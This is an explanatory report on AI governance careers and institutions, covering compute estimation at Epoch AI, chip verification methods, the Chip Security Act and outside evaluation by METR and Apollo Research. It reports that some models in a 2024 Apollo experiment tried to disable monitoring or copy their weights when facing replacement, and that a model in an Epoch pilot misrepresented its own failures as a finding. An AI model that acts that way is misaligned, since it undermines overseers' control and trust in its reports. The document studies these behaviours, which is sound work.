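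Open Philanthropy and several of GovAI's other funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Critics argue that these funders' money draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, and towards rules that large AI companies can easily afford. Politico's report on the 2023 executive order also raised concerns about influence, because Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

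GovAI replies that it refuses any donation that might compromise its independence or accuracy and does not currently accept money from for-profit organisations. It also asks people with strong conflicts of interest not to give opinions that could bias a decision. IAPS has a similar policy on donations.

These rules mainly guard against influence from companies. When GovAI left Oxford, readers of the announcement worried about its ties to DeepMind, where Dafoe would work while helping to lead the new non-profit. One reader asked how an employee of a Google subsidiary could help lead research on regulating companies like Google. GovAI's staff answered that most of their work had been cautious and that they had seldom argued for more or less regulation. They also said that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions.

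Another comment suggested that GovAI should accept money from outside effective altruism only if every board member agreed, implying that the existing funders were safe. A further comment pointed out that people find it hard to judge a tempting donation without bias, which applies just as much to a foundation's money. A foundation can also influence research without telling researchers what to conclude, because it chooses which institutes and subjects to support, and researchers with other interests may never be hired.

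GovAI's recent work is better evidence of its independence from philanthropic funders than its donation rules are. In 2025 it published research on jobs, public opinion and the use of AI in legal work, as well as on catastrophic risks. Toby Ord, a member of its board, wrote about how the shift towards using more compute at inference may affect AI governance. That shift poses a serious difficulty for rules based on training compute, the approach GovAI's own field favours.

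It is harder to tell what the institutes would have studied with different funders. Their leaders also know one another well, which could limit disagreement even without pressure from donors. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, sits on GovAI's board, as does Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI. Government contracts would not remove funders' influence, since an agency that pays for a study usually has a say in the research question.

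## Measuring compute at Epoch AI

Regulators such as the European AI Office mostly rely on developers to report their own training compute. Officials can check those reports against outside estimates, which also help them predict how many models a new threshold would cover. Epoch AI, a non-profit, produces many of these estimates.

In 2021 there was little data on AI compute. Lennart Heim, who was trying out the field before making a career in it, complained in *Transformative AI and Compute* that researchers had to build a dataset before they could analyse anything. Heim suspected that this was why so few people studied the subject.

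### From volunteers to about 30 staff

That same year, Epoch began as a group of volunteers who collected information about machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. In 2022 they published *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which estimated the training compute of more than 100 models, and then founded an organisation to continue the work.

*Announcing Epoch* names seven founders, including Heim and Jaime Sevilla, who still runs it. Their backgrounds covered machine learning, statistics, economics, forecasting, physics, and computer and software engineering. Sevilla had degrees in mathematics and computer engineering, and in the year Epoch started he paused a PhD on explaining Bayesian networks. The first advertised salaries were $60,000 to $80,000.

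Epoch had 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025, according to its annual report (Epoch AI, 2026). A March 2026 staff list in Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* has 22 names, including eight researchers and seven software, web or research engineers, so an engineer who doesn't want to write papers has a reasonable chance of fitting in. Built In Colorado's *Epoch AI*, a job-board listing from mid-2026, puts the staff at 30 and advertises fully remote work.

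Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent about $5 million. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it another $22.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That would last more than four years at the 2025 rate of spending, though Epoch is growing and will presumably spend it faster. Coefficient Giving has provided about 95% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount, so Epoch, like GovAI, would be in trouble if this funder stopped giving.

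### Estimating compute from a model's size and data

Epoch estimates training compute in two main ways. It can calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or it can work from the number of chips and how long they ran. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to allow both methods.

The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to *Llama 3.1*, a technical summary of the model. For each token, the chips multiply every parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. They then work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The total is therefore six operations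 per parameter per token:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta probably used the same formula, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The figure is almost four times the EU's threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, an analyst who uses the full trillion will overestimate its compute twentyfold. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so an analyst can simply use its total parameter count.

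### Estimating compute from the chips

Meta also reported that training the model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit numbers Meta used. At that speed, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

No large training run gets close to peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that chips often have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and that engineers can't always divide the work evenly. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, which is typically 30% to 50% for large runs. Meta reported about 40% for the main stage of training:

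(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

| Method | Main inputs | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip time, 30% utilisation | 30.84 million H100-hours | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Chip time, 40% utilisation | 30.84 million H100-hours | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Chip time, 50% utilisation | 30.84 million H100-hours | 5.5 × 10^25 |

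At 40% utilisation, the estimate from chip time is about 16% higher than the one from counting operations. The two would agree if average utilisation had been about 34.5%, which is plausible because some of the reported hours may have gone to interruptions or to later training not counted in the 15.6 trillion tokens. Every estimate in the table is well above the EU threshold, so the difference doesn't affect whether the model exceeds it.

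An analyst could easily make a bigger mistake by assuming that Meta used 8-bit numbers. The H100 is twice as fast with them, so the estimate would come out at 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because then it doesn't have to guess the utilisation.

### When companies publish neither figure

For some leading models, nobody outside the company knows the number of parameters, the amount of data or the chip time. Epoch then relies on press reports and comparisons with similar training runs. It can also use benchmark scores, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Researchers take models whose compute is known, fit a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and use it to estimate the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. But a developer with better algorithms gets the same scores with less compute, so the comparison works only between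 models of similar efficiency. Researchers also can't use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B were three times too high, the true total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a range of about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, which is too wide for an official to determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

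Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* therefore asked developers to publish their figures routinely. With a model's size, data and chip-hours, the AI Office could do both calculations and ask the company to explain any large gap. Epoch advised the AI Office in 2026 but hasn't published what the advice was about.

### Counting chips and data centres

Epoch also tracks chip sales and the largest data centres, because estimates for individual models can't show how much computing power a company or country has in reserve.

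The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You). Total capacity has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson), but that period includes a surge in sales in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate.

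Epoch uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to find out where the chips are. Electricity use links the buildings to the chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses, for a total of roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Meta's 16,384 H100s would have needed about 23 megawatts. An analyst can also work backwards from a site's electricity use to estimate how many chips it could power. A site that draws 100 megawatts has enough for about 73,000 H100s.

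In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. One zone had so few that its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that buildings were in use, but one of the four had not yet started up.

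Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside, assuming that Huawei installed chips about four months after selling them. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation. A 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100, and the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the relevant date, which seems reasonable for one of its main data centres.

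The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, last updated on 27 November. That is about 18 times the estimate for Horinger. Even if Horinger is at the top of its confidence interval, Colossus 2 is more than ten times as large, so policymakers can safely use this comparison.

Epoch's coverage is still far from complete. In July 2026 it was tracking more than 60 sites with about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By 18 November it was tracking 96, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. A company that wanted to hide its chips could still spread them over many smaller buildings.

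These jobs call for quite different skills, and few people would be good at all of them.

| Task | What it involves | Useful background |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a model's compute | Finding its size, data and hardware, and judging what a company has left out | Machine learning, computer engineering |
| Estimating chip sales | Reconciling company accounts with reports from the supply chain | Semiconductors, finance, statistics |
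| Measuring data centres | Recognising cooling and power equipment, reading permits, converting power into chips | Electrical or mechanical engineering, image analysis |
| Testing models | Building benchmarks and running models safely | Software engineering, cybersecurity |

### Who uses the figures

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* and a Federal Reserve research note on AI competition between advanced economies, both from 2025, cite Epoch's work, according to Epoch's annual report. The KIRA Center, a German think tank, relied heavily on Epoch's database of GPU clusters for a report on Germany's computing strategy and discussed the findings with senior policymakers. Epoch's staff have also briefed members of the US Congress and advised AISI. These examples, which Epoch chose itself, show that officials and their advisers use its data, though a citation doesn't prove that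 a figure changed anyone's decision.

Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It might calculate how many developers a threshold would cover and point out that keeping the number small means raising the threshold, but it wouldn't say whether to raise it. Someone who wants to argue for a particular rule would be happier at a think tank.

### Working for the companies it measures

Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The best-known dispute over this work concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't disclose this until that December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a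 verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have insisted on telling contributors sooner.

Epoch AI now publishes a list of funders and clients, and promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. It also considers whether it will have full editorial control before it takes on a project. When OpenAI paid for a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, Epoch kept 20 of them private, which lets it check whether a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen.

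These changes are sensible, but OpenAI was still a client in 2026, and Epoch publishes the size of its donations without saying how much each client pays. Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that they will rise most in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is awkward because investors read Epoch's figures.

The compute estimates are less exposed to this problem than the benchmarks, because anyone can repeat the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and dispute the utilisation figure. Readers can't inspect a secret set of mathematics problems, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

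When Epoch announced its founding in 2022, a reader objected that publicising the benefits of scale encourages companies to build bigger models. One of Epoch's staff replied that companies already had huge incentives to do so, but recalled at least three occasions when the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article because of such worries.

### Can AI models do the work?

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could replace Epoch's staff. Six models attempted regular tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important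 finding about the models it was testing.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of model capabilities. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

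The headline result slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch dropped chart-making from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. It also uses a language model to record which number format each developer used in training, with an error rate of 4% on a sample of 192 models.

Newcomers can therefore no longer expect to be paid for long to draw basic charts or collect data from papers, which is how Epoch's founders entered the field. Contract work on data centres may not last either. But a person still had to find and fix the mistakes in every task that failed in the test, and Epoch is hiring. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* advertised for researchers as well as senior researchers, and for an engineer to build cybersecurity benchmarks and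 stop models escaping from the test environment.

The harder problem is how junior researchers will learn to spot errors if models do the routine work people used to practise on. Applicants can get some of that practice on their own by estimating a new model's compute in two ways and working out why the answers disagree. An applicant who can explain the disagreement has shown the kind of judgement that GPT-6 Astra lacked in the pilot experiment.

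## Building ways to verify where chips are and what they run

Satellite images let Epoch AI estimate the computing power at Horinger to within a factor of about two. But an official enforcing an export licence needs to know whether particular chips are still where the buyer promised to keep them. A government that had signed a treaty limiting large training runs would also want to know what the other side's chips were running. In both cases someone else owns the chips, and the owner has good reasons not to let a foreign inspector read its code, its customers' data or its model weights. Engineers working on verification look for evidence that the owner can't easily fake and that reveals as little else as possible.

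Many verification designs are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that report or limit how the chip is used. Others rely on sensors elsewhere in the data centre.

### Checking a location from signal delay

A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with a secret key and sends back the result, and the server measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

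Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal covered the distance twice in at most that time:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server, but it may be much closer. Cables rarely run in a straight line, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to calculate its answer. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, and no signal can travel faster than light, so the measurement gives only a maximum distance. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector who couldn't rule out a radio link would use 1,500 km as the maximum.

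Suppose the server is in Singapore and the licence is for a data centre in Johor, just across the water in Malaysia. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply proves that the chip isn't on the mainland. A 30-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, a range that includes part of southern China. A congested connection could also delay a reply from Johor that long, so the inspector has a reason to look further but no proof of smuggling.

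With several servers, the inspector can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also using data about the network's infrastructure, because congestion and indirect routes make the estimate less precise. The method can usually identify a country or region, but not a building. Most export licences require only the country or region.

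The server also has to know which chip replied. Current designs rely on a secret key stored in the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested an alternative that uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes a chip's processors race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. They rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the program 480 times. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. The better of two runs identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

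This is a good result for a small experiment, but it is far from a working system. If the error rate for single runs stayed at 1.2%, one check of 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200 of them, and telling 100,000 chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel still have to find out whether the fingerprints survive transport and temperature changes. The server also has to subtract the running time, about 2.9 seconds, from the delay. If that time varied by only 1%, the distance limit would shift by 2,900 km.

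Key-based checks are closer to use. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a prototype already exists for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version. They rate ten ways to verify compliance and give delay checks their top rating for effectiveness and their lowest for intrusiveness. On-site inspections are equally effective but expensive and much more intrusive. They propose running delay checks continuously, asking for video when something looks wrong, and saving inspections for the riskiest cases. Delay checks only work on chips that are switched on and connected, so they can't detect chips sitting in a warehouse or on a ship.

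Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce delay checks in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue from MIRI's technical governance team, also rates them highly feasible but allows two to four years. Progress since 2025 may explain part of the difference. The opponents also differ, because a treaty has to hold up against a rival state, whereas Avellar and Grunewald consider an export check worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive.

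### Attesting what a chip runs

In attestation, a chip produces signed evidence about its software. When it starts up, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the firmware. A protected part of the chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. An inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. This shows which firmware the chip is running without exposing any of the owner's data.

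Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already do this as part of a feature called Confidential Computing, built for cloud customers who want to be sure the cloud provider isn't reading their data. An export official needs evidence the chip's owner can't falsify, which is harder to provide because the owner may have had the chip for years.

The same firmware can train a model or run one, so knowing the firmware isn't enough to tell what a chip is used for. A chip could also count its operations and sign the total. If the combined count for a site stayed below a compute threshold, nobody could have trained a model above that threshold using that site alone. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a more thorough scheme, in which firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights and the developer would keep enough records to prove later how training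 had produced it. Cryptographers are also developing proofs that let an inspector check that a calculation followed certain rules without seeing the inputs. For large models, producing these proofs still takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

Stronger versions may need new chips. The MIRI catalogue notes that H100s seem to have some protection against reinstalling old firmware, but that it probably isn't secure enough. It also discusses flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal to put a secure processor alongside each AI chip to enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on. If that processor were trustworthy enough, inspectors would hardly need to know where the chip was. But companies would keep using the millions of chips already sold, so the new hardware would take years to cover most computing power.

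### Monitoring a data centre from outside its chips

An inspector who doesn't trust the chips can take measurements outside them. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, suggested several ways to do this in a guide from about 2022. Devices on network switches could identify large training runs, and engineers could look for hidden data centres by their heat or electromagnetic emissions.

A network monitor could check whether chips are being used as declared by recording only the volume and timing of traffic, without reading its content. During training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so traffic between servers is heavy and regular. A site that answers users' requests can handle most of them on one server or a small group, so much less data moves between servers. The distinction between training and answering requests is becoming less clear, because developers now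 generate a lot of training data by running models.

Power readings are cruder but easy to collect. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 that Epoch uses, 10,000 chips draw about 14 megawatts. Running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who saw a steady 14 megawatts for a month would know that the site could have trained a model at the EU threshold, but not whether it had. If the operator had declared the chips idle, the reading would contradict the declaration.

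The three approaches need different specialists.

| Approach | What the inspector learns | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | The chip's maximum distance from a trusted server | Network engineers choose server sites and model delays; cryptographers design the exchange; firmware engineers make the chip reply quickly |
| Attestation | Which firmware or program the chip runs | Chip designers build in the key and the protected area; firmware engineers write the start-up checks; hardware security specialists test them |
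| Network and power monitoring | Whether a site's activity fits its declared use | Network and electrical engineers build the sensors; hardware security specialists protect them from interference |

### Tamper resistance, privacy and cost

A chip's owner can take it apart in private. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia didn't design Confidential Computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. BlueDot Impact suggests that making tampering too expensive at scale might be good enough. This is sensible because a smuggler usually needs thousands of chips. Many designers also try to make tampering visible so inspectors can find it later. But inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

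How much privacy the owner loses depends on the method. A delay check needs only the chip's identity and its response time. A record of programs or network traffic can reveal what a company is working on and when, and the agency that receives it may want to know more than the rules allow. Both sides also have to trust the equipment. A Chinese operator would not want an American sensor whose design it couldn't examine, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about a Chinese one.

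Cost matters most at BIS, which has to act on the results. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, more than twice its implied budget in early 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even this wouldn't be enough, and recommend verification methods that exporters or private auditors can carry out. BIS has no system for accrediting these auditors. If it created one, auditing firms would need people who can tell a working server from a fake.

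### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, demand for this work depends heavily on the Chip Security Act. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification for advanced chips before export, according to Legis1. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips.

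The Chip Security Act may create fewer hardware jobs than its name suggests. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) contains a July 2025 version that would let a company comply through regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that controlled the chips, or delay checks. An exporter could choose audits and leave its chips unchanged.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The House's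 text of the defence bill, published five days later, contains new chip-tracking requirements (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had yet to vote on that text.

That is further than most AI bills get, but the bill could still change. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the president signed the new bill at the end of December with the 180-day deadline intact, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of June 2027. Avellar and Grunewald estimate about a year for delay checks, so many exporters might have to start with audits.

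### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia and its allies have disputed that tracking is needed or feasible. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes and disputes this remark. The Super Micro charges and the investigation of Megaspeed have made Huang's position very hard to defend.

The technical objection deserves more attention. Nvidia had said it couldn't track its products after selling them, according to TechSpot. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster had said in 2025 that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed at the time agreed. He later said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical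 discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster's account is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's products support his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips similarly (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). In both examples the owners want to know where their chips are, so the examples show that the measurement is possible, but not that it would work against an owner who wanted to deceive the server.

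Nvidia also worries about losing customers' trust. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials accused it of selling chips with tracking and remote shutdown built in. Nvidia denied this and argued that hidden controls would give hackers a way into its customers' systems. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says delay checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It also says reliable checks would help Nvidia by letting the United States approve more exports.

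The supporters are mostly right about delay checks, since a chip can answer a timing challenge without accepting any other command. Their case is weaker for the stricter bill Foster plans in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, verified before it could connect. An error or a stolen key could then shut down a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's. That bill would create much more work for firmware and security engineers than the current one, and customers would have better reasons to object.

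### Who employs people to build these tools

Few employers specialize in this work so far. MIRI's technical governance team works out what a treaty would have to verify and which mechanisms could verify it, so its researchers write more than they build. The team has advertised a researcher position in the San Francisco Bay Area at $120,000 to $200,000 and a manager position at up to $230,000, according to the job board AI Safety Careers.

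Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield, works more directly with hardware. The same job board listed a post there leading work on AI hardware security and verification, based in Sheffield or remote within the UK, for £50,000 to £75,000. Most AISI offers start at £65,000, well above the bottom of that range, but AISI has little work for engineers who want to build devices.

People also do this work at start-ups, at universities and through fellowships. Happel works at TamperSec, a start-up, and Tee did the fingerprinting project as a fellow at Pivotal Research. The PRISM Lab at the University of Arizona studies hardware security and private computing. Harper Gibbs, an undergraduate who did research there, spent the summer of 2026 working on ways to verify inference as an ERA fellow. Deeksha Dangwal, another ERA fellow that summer, is a computer architect who used to work at Meta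 (ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*).

Chip makers have a great advantage because they know how their products work. Because Nvidia keeps its designs secret, Tee and Happel had to develop their program by trial and error, and they say inside knowledge would greatly help anyone testing its security. An engineer at Nvidia or AMD can put a feature into millions of chips, but only if the company wants it or the law requires it.

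Public funders can pay for designs that no company would build by itself. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, has been involved in the FlexHEG proposal, and Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple of its Safeguarded AI programme co-wrote a 2025 report on it. It is easier to get a grant for a prototype than to find buyers for a finished product, since few chip owners would pay to be monitored. Specialist firms will therefore depend on grants and on laws like the Chip Security Act for some time.

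### 80,000 Hours' advice to hardware engineers

The careers charity 80,000 Hours encourages people who already understand AI hardware to move into governance. Its review, *AI hardware*, warns that becoming an expert is difficult and "will not be a good fit for most people". The work requires strong mathematics and science, and the most useful knowledge comes from years of studying or building hardware.

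The charity's advice depends on a person's experience and education. Experienced engineers can apply for fellowships or research posts, and some can move directly into senior roles. They can also keep their jobs and advise policy researchers on the side. Graduates with a relevant degree but no experience may do better to work in the chip industry first, ideally at a company such as Nvidia. The charity isn't sure that hardware is the right choice for people with neither a relevant degree nor experience, unless the subject particularly excites them.

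80,000 Hours warns that restricting chips could worsen international tensions or concentrate power, and that an engineer who makes chips cheaper or faster may speed up the AI development it worries about. Salaries in industry can also make it hard to leave, so the charity suggests saving more than usual.

Parts of the review are out of date. It estimates that in mid-2023, 10 to 20 full-time equivalents worked on compute governance with catastrophic risks in mind, and another 3 to 12 forecast AI progress from hardware trends. It also expresses uncertainty about whether governments would hire hardware experts directly, but the European AI Office has since advertised for people who understand AI chips and data centres. The warning about fit still seems right, because a policy researcher can't learn to test a chip's security by reading alone.

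A graduate student working near quantum-computing hardware wrote about trying to apply the charity's earlier advice. Around the start of 2021, the student spent about 100 hours looking into AI hardware careers. The student planned to take a course in photonics, do an internship with real AI hardware, join a reading group on technology policy and apply for a government science fellowship. The student wanted to do technical research with occasional periods in government, and had a job in quantum computing as a fallback.

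The student had assumed that one more hardware expert would add little to forecasts of AI progress, because a detailed forecast already existed. A researcher who worked on such forecasts disagreed. The existing forecast used the sale price of chips and left out costs such as electricity and buildings, and the researcher struggled to find hardware experts with time to help. Because the student had published a tentative plan and asked for criticism, they were able to correct an important mistake before it affected any career decision.

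A newcomer today can test their fit more directly. The 480 runs in Tee and Happel's main experiment took about 23 minutes of chip time, on GPUs that anyone can rent. Designing the program took far longer, but Tee and Happel have published the code and data, so a student could check whether the fingerprints stay the same from week to week.

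## Evaluating models from outside, and governance work inside AI companies

Someone who monitors a data centre may be able to tell that a company has trained a large model, but not whether the model would deceive its users or help an attacker. Finding that out requires testing the model and looking at how the company develops and uses it. AISI and CAISI do some of this work for governments. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also do it, with the companies' permission, and the companies have their own teams.

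### What METR and Apollo Research test

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which announced in September 2023 that the group would become independent, according to METR's *Updates*. METR used to focus on what agents can do without help, but now also examines whether they might take actions nobody intended and whether anyone would notice.

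Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person four hours, its time horizon is four hours, however quickly the model works.

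The method stops working when a model completes nearly every task, because too few results remain near 50% to determine the curve. In an August 2026 job advertisement, METR said that the measure was close to that point and that it expected to start using a replacement within 6 to 18 months. The advertisement sought an engineer to make evaluations faster and more reliable, so much of the work is ordinary software engineering.

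Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, focuses on deception by AI models. In a 2024 experiment, Apollo gave models a goal and let them find documents suggesting that their developers planned to replace them. Some models tried to switch off their monitoring or copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server. In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI on training models to avoid such behaviour. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the drop. This kind of project may suit a researcher who wants to help fix models as well as measure them, though ideally someone else would then test the fix.

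### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period, or a little over half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

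Six METR employees had desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic called this "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

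METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists its redaction terms at the top. Anthropic could redact any non-public information before METR published. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

The main measurement is how fast a single score has grown, which Anthropic calculates from many benchmark results using its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

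Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

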